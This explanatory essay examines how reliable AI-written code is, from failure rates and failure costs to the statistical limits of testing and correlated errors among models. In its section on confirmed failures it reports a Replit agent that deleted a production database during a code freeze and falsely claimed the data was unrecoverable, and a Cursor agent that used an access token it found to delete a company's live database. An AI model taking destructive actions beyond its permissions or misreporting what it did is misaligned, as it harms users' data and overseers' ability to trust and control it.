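Newer agents probably make fewer mistakes on the same task, but people may also give them harder tasks and check their work less. He et al. tried to separate the effect of three new models from that of developers using AI more, but couldn't. At Google, the revert rate for AI changes stayed mostly below the rate for human changes during a year when the company deployed several generations of models.

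### Faults that nobody has noticed

These studies can only count faults that someone finds. If the shop's function wrongly charges for shipping on orders of exactly 50 euros and no customer complains, it counts as a success.

People may notice a larger share of the faults in one group's code than in the other's, which would bias the comparison. Suppose 6% of agents' changes and 5% of human changes are faulty. If people notice a third of the agents' faults within a month and half of the human ones, the measured rates are 2% and 2.5%, so the agents look better although their code is worse. If maintainers distrust AI and look harder at its code, the bias goes the other way.

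A company could compare its own AI-written and human-written code more fairly by picking merged changes of similar size and purpose from each group, hiding who wrote them, and having the same testers spend equal time trying to break each one.

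## When fewer errors per change still mean greater losses

Suppose a company ran that comparison and found that the AI's changes were faulty half as often as the programmers'. If the company then handed its coding to the AI, it could still lose more to faults than before, because its losses also depend on how many changes it makes and how much each failure costs.

### More changes, more failures

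In Angel's example, a programmer's changes fail 10% of the time and an AI's only 5%, but the AI submits ten times as many. If the programmer makes 10 changes and one fails, the AI makes 100 and five fail, so the AI causes five times as many failures despite its lower failure rate.

To keep the number of failures steady, the failure rate has to fall by the same factor as the number of changes rises. If changes increased eightfold, as the amount of code per engineer did at Anthropic, a 10% failure rate would have to drop to 1.25%. A 10% rate is realistic, since Angel cites surveys in which human teams' failure rates range from 5% to more than 30%.

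In June 2026 New Relic, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 200 engineering leaders. *The Rollback Is the Product* (2026), by a programmer who writes as paddo, reports that 94% of them rated AI code better than human code at review, yet 78% had seen more production incidents they traced to AI code. Both answers could be right if the amount of code grew faster than its quality improved. But these are only the leaders' opinions, and paddo points out that the survey didn't match reviewed changes with later failures.

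Five times as many failures might be worth accepting for ten times as much useful software. If each change is worth $300 and each failure costs $1,000, the programmer's 10 changes bring in $3,000 and lose $1,000, for a gain of $2,000. The AI's 100 changes bring in $30,000 and lose $5,000, for a gain of $25,000. Failures per unit of useful work, which the AI has halved, would then be a fairer measure than total failures.

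But the 90 extra changes are unlikely to be worth as much as the first 10, because most teams start with the work that matters most. Suppose the extra ones are worth $40 each. Each also carries an expected failure cost of 5% × $1,000 = $50, so on average it loses the company $10. The AI's total gain is now $1,600, less than the programmer's. The company would have gained the most, $2,500, by having the AI make only the 10 valuable changes.

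More output is therefore a good answer to Angel only while the value of each additional change exceeds the harm from the failures it is likely to cause. He accepts that answer himself for disposable software, where a failure does almost no harm.

A survey by Undo, a debugging company, suggests that much of the extra code isn't reaching customers as extra value. It covered 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, critical software. Stokel-Walker's *AI code causes real world production outages* (2026) reports that 79% of them say their release cycles are no faster than before AI. They estimate that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code. Undo benefits if managers worry about debugging. The survey's headline figure, that 81% had an AI-linked production incident within six months, means little without a comparison,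 because a large company that merges thousands of changes should expect at least one incident, whoever wrote them.

A large number of changes can also overwhelm the people who install them. In November 2026, outages hit several American banks, Microsoft's email service and the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week. AI models had found thousands of security flaws in the previous months, and companies were hurrying to patch them before attackers could exploit them. Deutscher's *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed patching "on much larger scale" than before. In Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner links botched patches to the outages at the banks and the NSA. Neither article says that AI wrote the patches, so these outages are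 evidence about the volume of changes, not the quality of AI code.

The disruption may also have been worth it. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. But he compared the disruption to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is better than letting the bridge collapse.

### When a few failures cost most of the money

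An AI with fewer failures can also cost more because some of its failures are far more expensive than others. Suppose human changes fail 10% of the time and each failure costs $1,000, so the expected loss is $100 per change. The AI's changes fail 5% of the time. Of those failures, 98% also cost $1,000, but 2% cost $100,000, perhaps because they expose customers' records. In dollars, the AI's expected loss per change is

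$$0.05 \times (0.98 \times 1{,}000 + 0.02 \times 100{,}000) = 149$$

The AI fails half as often and costs 49% more. To find the break-even point, let *s* be the share of the AI's failures that are severe, and set its expected loss equal to the human one:

$$0.05 \times \left[(1-s) \times 1{,}000 + s \times 100{,}000\right] = 100 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{1}{99} \approx 1.01\%$$

More generally, if the human and AI failure rates are $f_H$ and $f_{AI}$, and a severe failure costs *R* times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even share is

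$$s = \frac{f_H / f_{AI} - 1}{R - 1}$$

Here is what that means for an AI that fails half as often as people:

| Cost of a severe failure | Break-even share of the AI's failures | One severe failure in |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 11.1% | 180 changes |
| $100,000 | 1.01% | 1,980 changes |
| $1,000,000 | 0.10% | 19,980 changes |

These figures assume that people never cause a severe failure, which understates human losses. If 1% of human failures also cost $100,000, the human loss rises to $199 per change, above the AI's $149. The AI's break-even share of severe failures then rises to about 3%. If severe failures made up the same share of failures for both, the AI's losses would be half as large, however much each severe failure cost.

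So the objection holds only if the AI's failures are severe more often than human ones, and there is little evidence on whether they are. In Xia and Miller's study, agents' code had more warnings than human code, and the gap was wider for serious security warnings, but a warning may not lead to a loss.

How much damage a failure does often depends more on what the code controls than on who wrote it. Moonwell lends cryptocurrency to people who pledge other cryptocurrency as security. In February 2026, a change to its price feeds valued a token called cbETH at $1.12, when its market price was around $2,200. Pledged cbETH then looked almost worthless, and other users and their trading bots rushed to take advantage. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, borrowers lost 1,096 of the tokens, and Moonwell was left with about $1.8 million in bad debt.

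The pull request listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. Rekt's *Moonwell* reports that an AI reviewer had examined all four changed files and a person had approved the change. A check that rejected any price drop of more than 99% would probably have stopped it.

The security auditor who first blamed Claude later said that senior developers could have made the same mistake, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great, a website that records cryptocurrency failures. Moonwell had taken on almost $3.7 million in bad debt three months earlier, after mispricing a different asset.

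### What an average over all tasks hides

A change to Moonwell's price feeds and a correction to its help page would count equally in an average failure rate. Averages also don't show how agents' performance differs between kinds of task.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents, from the same 2025 dataset as several of the studies of merged code. Projects merged 71% of them. The rate was 84% for documentation, 79% for changes to CI and 74% for changes to the build process, but 64% for bug fixes and 55% for attempts to make programs faster.

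Even the figures for each task can mislead. Agents seem to do worse at bug fixes than at new features, which projects merged about 71% of the time. But when the agents are taken one by one, that holds only for Devin:

| Agent | New features merged | Bug fixes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 81% of 10,019 | 82% of 4,338 |
| Copilot | 38% of 1,661 | 42% of 1,993 |
| Devin | 54% of 1,904 | 43% of 1,249 |
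| Cursor | 60% of 616 | 68% of 411 |
| Claude Code | 57% of 250 | 57% of 115 |
| All five | 71% of 14,450 | 64% of 8,106 |

Codex had by far the highest merge rate, and it made 69% of the features but only 54% of the fixes. That raises the combined rate for features. A team using Codex would be wrong to restrict it to features because of the bottom row.

Merge rates don't measure how often agents make errors, either. Ehsani and colleagues looked into why 562 pull requests weren't merged. Nobody had meaningfully responded to 228 of them, and 142 duplicated other work. Only 133 had a problem in the code, usually a failed build or test. Projects may also merge documentation readily because mistakes in it do little harm, rather than because agents make fewer of them. The study doesn't show which tasks agents get wrong most often, but it does show how much a single overall figure can leave out.

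Results also vary by project, as they do for code after the merge. In the comments on Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, one programmer says Claude Code worked well on a new project but struggled with complicated reinsurance software. He had to redo most of the tasks he used it for, and the change for the largest one worked in a single case and broke all the others. Another commenter, who mostly builds new projects, says everything he has made with Claude Code runs fine. Both may be right about their own work, so averaging their results would not accurately describe either programmer's experience.

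The same applies to users. One version of the shop's checkout might fail at random on 1% of orders, while another fails on 0.5%, always for customers whose address has no house number. With the first version, nearly everyone whose order fails can get it through by trying again. The second fails half as often, but it shuts out the same customers every time. The owner might never notice, because those customers don't appear in the sales figures.

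### Who gains the speed and who bears the loss

Companies usually compare the costs they pay themselves. Suppose the AI saves a company $30 per change, and the expected loss rises from $100 to $149 as before. If customers bear 80% of the losses, the company's own share rises by only $9.80, so it gains $20.20 per change. Its customers lose another $39.20, which leaves the company and its customers together $19 worse off.

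Moonwell's borrowers were in roughly the same position as the customers. They had no part in writing or checking the price feed, but they lost their tokens when it failed. Liability law can move some of these costs back to the seller, though the new European rules leave out many business losses. A company that wants an honest comparison has to count its customers' losses along with its own, even those it will never have to pay for.

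The gain and the loss can also fall on different people within one company. Newport tells of a senior engineer in Silicon Valley who guessed that Claude Code had cut a week-long task to two days. Features he built with it later crashed the company's product twice. The company had shared in the extra speed, but his boss threatened to fire him if the product crashed again, and he went back to writing most of his code by hand.

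### Failures that companies have confirmed

Outsiders rarely learn whether AI caused an outage, and companies and reporters often disagree. Two disputed cases at Amazon, for example, are not good evidence about AI-written code. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone had deleted the reference before a meeting (Fortune, 2026). Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents on its shopping site had involved AI tools, and that none had involved AI-written code. In the one incident, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki. The newspaper also linked an interruption at Amazon's cloud business to an AI coding tool, but Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and has since required a second engineer's review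 for access to live systems.

Two other companies have confirmed that a coding agent deleted live data. The first is Replit, whose customers build apps by describing them to an agent. In July 2025 its agent deleted the production database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, his community for people in the software business. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and SaaStr adds that the agent falsely claimed the records were unrecoverable.

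Replit used the same database for previews, testing and the live app, so the agent could damage real data while working on the code. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the company was already beginning to separate the databases automatically. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) reports that Replit restored the data and has since kept its agent away from live data during development by default.

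The second case, in April 2026, involved PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database with a single command. The agent had been trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's computer. It then sent the command to Railway, which hosted the database, to delete the storage volume. Railway gives its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

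Several safeguards were missing. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request from a program took effect immediately. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable.

Railway recovered the data, and deletions requested by programs now wait 48 hours too. Abdelwahab sums up the company's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". With the delay, somebody can probably undo the deletion if an agent deletes the wrong database again, though the delay doesn't make that mistake any less likely.

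In both cases the agent acted directly on live data, so there was no pull request to test or review. A mistake in merged code can look much more ordinary. Schneier's *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025) describes an AI that, while moving code from one file to another, changed a `break`, which exits a loop, to a `continue`, which skips to the next pass. The program got stuck in the loop and the system crashed.

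### Limiting the damage with staged rollout and rollback

A company can also reduce the loss from a faulty change after releasing it. A staged rollout starts with a small share of customers and gradually adds the rest. In an automatic rollback, a monitoring program restores the old version when errors or delays exceed a limit.

Suppose a faulty change to the shop's discounts would make 200 orders an hour fail if every customer had it. The monitoring program raises an alarm after 20 failures, and a person then needs half an hour to restore the old version. Here is how many orders fail under different arrangements:

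| Release | Time until the alarm | Failures before the alarm | Failures after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone, a person rolls back | 6 minutes | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| To 5% first, a person rolls back | 2 hours | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| To everyone, automatic rollback in a minute | 6 minutes | 20 | 3 | 23 |

Starting with 5% of customers reduces the damage done after the alarm, while somebody works on the problem, but not the number of failures it takes to raise the alarm. Fast automatic rollback has nearly the same effect in this example, but staging gives better protection if the monitoring program is slow to detect failures.

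Large companies use both. paddo reports that Vercel, which hosts websites, releases a new version to 5% of users, then 10%, 25% and 50%, with six hours at each stage. Amazon starts with one machine and takes most of a week to reach all its regions. Stripe released 5,978 new versions of its payment software in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of them, or 18%, while the service stayed available more than 99.999% of the time. Stripe hasn't said how many of those rollbacks were false alarms.

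These methods depend on somebody or something noticing the fault in time. If the shop wrongly charges for shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros, the order still goes through and triggers no alert. With Vercel's stages, the fault would affect every customer after a day.

Some faults also appear only in rare conditions. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces its November email outage to a hidden defect in a Windows configuration. The defect caused problems only when maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the email service's servers, and North American use was at its peak. A trial of a few hours with a few customers would probably have missed it. Microsoft doesn't attribute the defect to AI.

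Rolling back the code can't recall an email, return a payment or restore deleted records. A company also can't roll back an app that people have already installed on their phones. At Moonwell, correcting the price feed required five days of voting and waiting that nobody could skip, so borrowers kept losing tokens after the team knew about the mistake.

### Choosing the check for each class of change

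All this argues against deciding once, for a whole company, whether to delegate coding to AI. It is better to sort changes into classes by how much harm a fault could do and how easily someone could undo it. For each class, a team can then compare the expected cost of every combination of writer *w* (a person or an agent) and set of checks *k*:

$$\text{cost}_{w,k} = W_w + V_k + p_{w,k} \times L_k$$

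As before, *W* is the cost of writing, *V* the cost of checking, *p* the chance of a fault and *L* the loss. *L* depends on the checks because a staged rollout or an undo period reduces the loss from a given fault.

Suppose the shop's owner has an agent write the code and is deciding whether to pay 40 euros for a person to review each change. The reviewer catches half of the faults that the tests miss. These are invented figures for the cost of checks and faults, leaving out the writing:

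| Change | Chance a fault passes the tests | Loss per fault | Expected cost, tests only | Expected cost with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the help page | 5% | €100 | €5 | €42.50 |
| Change how discounts work | 5% | €3,000 | €150 | €115 |
| Delete old customer records | 2% | €100,000 | €2,000 | €1,040 |

The owner should skip the review for the help page and pay for it in the other two cases, though there may be better options. If each failed order costs 25 euros, the 120 failures in the earlier example account for the 3,000-euro loss from a discount fault. Releasing the change to 5% of customers first cuts the failures to 25 and the loss to 625 euros. The expected cost is then about 31 euros without a review and about 56 with one, so the owner no longer needs the review.

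A staged rollout helps much less with the customer records, because each deletion is permanent. The owner can instead have the program hide records for 30 days before erasing them, as Railway did. If that reduces the loss from a fault to 2,000 euros, the expected cost without a review is 40 euros, compared with 1,040 euros with a review but permanent deletion. If the owner can't make the deletion reversible, the review costs little compared with the loss it prevents, and a second reviewer might be worth paying for too.

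The owner should do the same calculation for a human programmer in each class. An agent may be the better choice for the help page and the discounts but the worse one for deleting records, even if its failure rate is lower across all three combined.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its class. paddo describes how a change to database permissions at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for much of the web, led to an outage of nearly six hours in November 2025. Any change that can delete data, move money or alter who has access, even a single line, belongs in the strictest class.

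For that class, Hall recommends requiring a separate authorisation step and rehearsing the recovery. He would also withhold live passwords from agents that only need to write code, which would have protected the databases at both Replit and PocketOS even if the agents had made the same decisions.

The chance of a severe fault, such as the 2% in the last row of the table, is the hardest figure to fill in because few teams make enough changes of that kind to measure it.

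## What testing can show about rare and shared failures

The shop's owner could try to measure that 2% by counting faults. If 2% of an agent's changes to the deletion code went wrong, there would be only a 5% chance of 149 good changes in a row. A streak that long would be good evidence that the true rate is lower, but a shop that changes this code five times a year would need about 30 years to make that many changes.

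Automated tests run fast enough to rule out common failures in minutes, but for most software they still can't rule out very rare ones. Adding a second program or checker helps less than people expect if both make the same mistakes.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a share *p* of its inputs. The chance that *n* independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

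$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and they call the shortcut the rule of three. Drug companies use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

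After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 3 / 3,000, or one failure in 1,000 runs. The program may be much better than that, or even perfect, but the tests can't show it. If one of the 3,000 runs had failed, the bound would rise to about one in 630.

Smaller sets of tests show much less. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers an AI model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000. A safety test with 313 prompts would produce no harmful answers 73% of the time.

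For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the rule requires three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut that to 34 years.

The rule depends on four assumptions:

- The tests resemble real use. Suppose one order in 500 comes to exactly 50 euros, the amount that the shop's faulty `> 50` gets wrong. A sample of 3,000 real orders would include about six of them. But if a generator picks amounts at random between 0 and 100 euros, to the cent, 3,000 tests will miss 50.00 about 74% of the time. The owner would then conclude that at most one order in 1,000 goes wrong, when the true figure is one in 500.
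- The runs are independent. Running the same 30 orders 100 times each counts as 30 tests, not 3,000.
- The oracle notices every failure. If it notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If it shares the program's misreading of the request, a clean result says nothing about that mistake.
- The software stays the same.

### Why tests can't confirm extreme reliability

Aviation rules set a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for airliners. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that makes this target look reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

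Engineers may be able to predict when a program will reach its reliability target by extrapolating from the improvement after each bug fix, but finding the remaining bugs can still take impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli used data from a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed its bugs. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At ten inputs a second, finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

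They found one exception. If a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. They thought this would seldom help with the systems they cared about, since a flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second. It is more useful for a program that calculates a monthly bill, if something can check each answer within a tenth of a second.

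Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in terms of belief. Someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing should put its chance of surviving another *t* hours at

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Even odds of a billion more hours would require either a billion hours of testing without a failure or strong reasons to trust the program before testing begins.

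Rare faults also add up. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A program with 1,000 such faults would fail about every five years, and fixing any one of them would barely change that rate. If 5,000 customers ran the program continuously, there would be a failure somewhere among them about every nine hours.

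American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. That would take a fleet of 100 test cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars' death rate was about the same as people's, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

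Common failures are much easier to measure. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a driverless car has a lower injury rate. This is why Waymo can now report a convincing reduction in injury crashes. Its 271.3 million driverless miles are also close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's example, but it drove most of them as a taxi service, after the decision to let the cars carry passengers.

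### When the code or the model changes

Waymo also updated its software during those miles, and coding agents can change a program far more often. Suppose the shop handles 500 orders a day and an agent merges a change every night. Each version then serves at most 500 orders, so customers' orders alone cannot bring the bound on the current version's failure rate below 3/500, or 0.6%, even after ten years without a failure.

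Evidence about a program's previous version is still somewhat relevant to the new one if the change was small. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and only a long run without failures can show that it didn't. They report that some large systems reach a point where the next fix is as likely to make the program less reliable as more reliable.

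A team can keep the parts of a system separate and the connections between them simple, so that a change to the help page is unlikely to affect discounts and most of the earlier evidence about discounts still holds. A team can also repeat the tests. If the shop can simulate 3,000 fresh, realistic orders each night, it can restore the one-in-1,000 bound for every new version before customers see it.

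An agent's good record may not carry over to a new model. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its projects and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance of another success as $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes out of ten therefore justify only 92% confidence in the eleventh project. Even that figure assumes the eleventh is similar work done in the same way, which is doubtful with a new model, though the new model may well be better.

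Replacing an AI model inside a product changes how the product behaves, even if nobody edits the code. Much of StrongDM's software contains such a model.

Some researchers are working on ways to use evidence gathered before a system changes. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes work that combines evidence from safe driving with the developers' existing confidence. Later versions of this work allow for changes in the car or its use, but strong claims remain hard to prove. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) focuses on kinds of failure that existing safeguards wouldn't handle. It proposes a way to decide when the chance of meeting another such kind is low enough to release an AI system.

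### Independent programs that fail together

If nobody can show that one program is reliable enough, engineers can write several and let them vote. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. With three programs that each fail with probability *p*, the vote can go wrong only if at least two fail at once. If their failures are independent, the chance of that is

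$$3p^2 - 2p^3 \approx 3p^2$$

Three programs that each fail once in a million runs would then fail together only three times in a trillion.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

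Twenty-three of the programs got more than 99.9% of the tests right. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as we would expect if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those tests. Four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees rather than zero.

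Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with agents. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests:

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
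| Tests that two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 127 | 115 |

The agents' most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' models.

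The comparison between agents' and people's shared failures depends on which programs it includes. Agents' failures seem to overlap less in the table, but the agents' 13 programs in Pascal, the language the students used, had 419 shared failures, when about three would be expected if the programs failed independently.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures in a million tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very poor program had caused 56% of all the failures, and voting is good at overruling a single bad program. It helps much less when two of the three programs share a mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 tests.

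### How often AI models make the same mistake

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of programs in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Asking the model to reason step by step or be creative made almost no difference to which tests its programs failed.

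Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. This matters because people most want a second opinion on edge cases. The models were mostly small or old, so the exact figures may not apply to today's agents.

Studies of other tasks have found similar overlap in models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

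It isn't clear whether better models will share fewer mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more errors in common, as did models from the same developer. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs failed on more distinctive sets of tests. The results may differ because a multiple-choice question gives every model the same plausible wrong answer, while a program can go wrong in many ways.

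### Two checkers that miss the same fault

The same problem affects a team that has one AI test the code and another review it. Let *a* and *b* be the chances that each checker misses a fault. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is *ab*. In general it is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent checkers to 1 for two that always miss the same faults. Here is what happens to 1,000 faults if each checker misses 10% of them:

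| Correlation | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 32.5 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

Two checkers can miss many of the same faults even if neither influences the other. Suppose 900 of the faults are easy, and each checker misses 5% of those, while 100 are hard, and each misses 55%. Each checker still misses 100 in total. On average, both will miss 2.25 of the easy faults and 30.25 of the hard ones, which gives the 32.5 in the table. Littlewood and Strigini give this as one reason why separately written programs fail together.

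In *TestSuiteBench*, tests written by different models missed many of the same planted faults. Claude Opus 5's tests caught 54% of the faults, and adding two other models' tests raised that to only 59%. Each of the other two sets caught about 38% on its own, so the three together would have caught about 82% if their misses had been independent.

A team can measure the overlap in the same way, by planting faults and counting how many get past both checkers. That works for ordinary faults but not for extremely rare ones. Butler and Finelli give an example in which two programs fail together once in ten million hours. An engineer could test them for 100 years, probably never see a joint failure, and wrongly conclude that they fail independently.

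### One flaw in many products

When thousands of companies use the same model, the same mistake can also appear in many of their products. Suppose 10,000 shops each ask an agent for a login page, and each page has a 1% chance of a particular security hole. If the mistakes are independent, about 100 shops will have the hole. If the model makes the mistake either every time or never, there is a 99% chance that no shop has the hole and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average is 100 shops in both cases, but only the second could shut down online shopping for a week.

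Real models fall in between. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, C++ programs from the same model scored 0.76 for similarity, where 1 means identical, while programs from different models scored 0.55. But the programs compared were many attempts at the same contest problem, and companies' requests and codebases vary much more.

Many software products already share flaws because they use the same libraries. But when a flaw is found in a library, its maintainers can publish one corrected version and a list of affected releases. If a model has written a slightly different version of the flaw into each company's code, every company has to find and fix its own. AI could help companies find these flaws, but it could also help attackers find them.

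### Do these limits matter for ordinary software?

Most programs don't need to be so reliable that testing can't confirm it. If a shop's software fails on one order in 1,000 and each failure costs 25 euros, the shop loses an average of 2.5 cents per order. If about 3,000 realistic tests all pass, the shop can be roughly 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than that, and the tests may take only a few minutes. Even where failures are dangerous, designers can often avoid relying on perfect software. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines that never assumed safety software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. A plant that needed more safety than that had to get it from separate protection systems.

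Random testing can find rare faults with fewer tests than the rule of three suggests, since one failing test is enough to reveal a fault. At 1,000 tests a second, three billion tests take 35 days. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines sampling with mathematical analysis of the code, which can determine the results for some groups of inputs without running them, so that only the rest need sampling. A test generator can also favour inputs that are likely to cause failures, such as orders of exactly 50 euros. This finds more bugs, but the tests no longer resemble real use, so the failure rate has to be estimated from a separate sample.

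In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made much longer tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the oracle judges results correctly and whether the simulated environment matches the real one.

A proof does not rely on sampling, so it is the best answer to rare failures in the parts of a system that people can specify precisely. But a shared misunderstanding can still get into the specification. Ron and colleagues found that some programs failed because the original text was unclear about how to measure an angle, and someone writing a formal specification from that text could have misread it in the same way.

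Human errors overlap too, as the students showed, so shared mistakes are a reason to choose checkers that differ from the author, not to prefer human programmers in general. In the experiment by LeGris and colleagues, people and AI models struggled with different puzzles. If they also struggle with different code, a human reviewer could add more to an AI's review than an equally accurate second AI could.

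### What aviation requires beyond test results

Some software does need extreme reliability, and regulators have to approve it without being able to measure that. For airliners, American and European regulators accept DO-178C, a standard that sets requirements according to how bad a failure could be. At the strictest level, for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, developers must provide several kinds of evidence:

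- Links from every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and from the code back to a requirement. Code that nobody asked for must be explained or removed.
- Reviews of the requirements, the design and the code, with someone other than the author responsible for many of the checks.
- Tests at boundary values, such as an order of exactly 50 euros.
- A measurement of what the tests exercised. If a decision depends on several conditions, the tests must show that each one can change the result by itself.
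- Records of every version and every known problem, so that others can reproduce what the developers tested.

Developers must also qualify any tool that replaces one of these steps if nobody checks the tool's output. So they couldn't stop checking an agent's code just because the agent had a good record.

The standard doesn't ask for a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) quote the reason given in an earlier version, that "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". They objected that regulators required a very low failure rate but accepted evidence that couldn't establish it. In 2011 they added that the industry still had little hard evidence of how much its recommended practices improved reliability.

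Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that developers can measure reliability in at least some cases, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.
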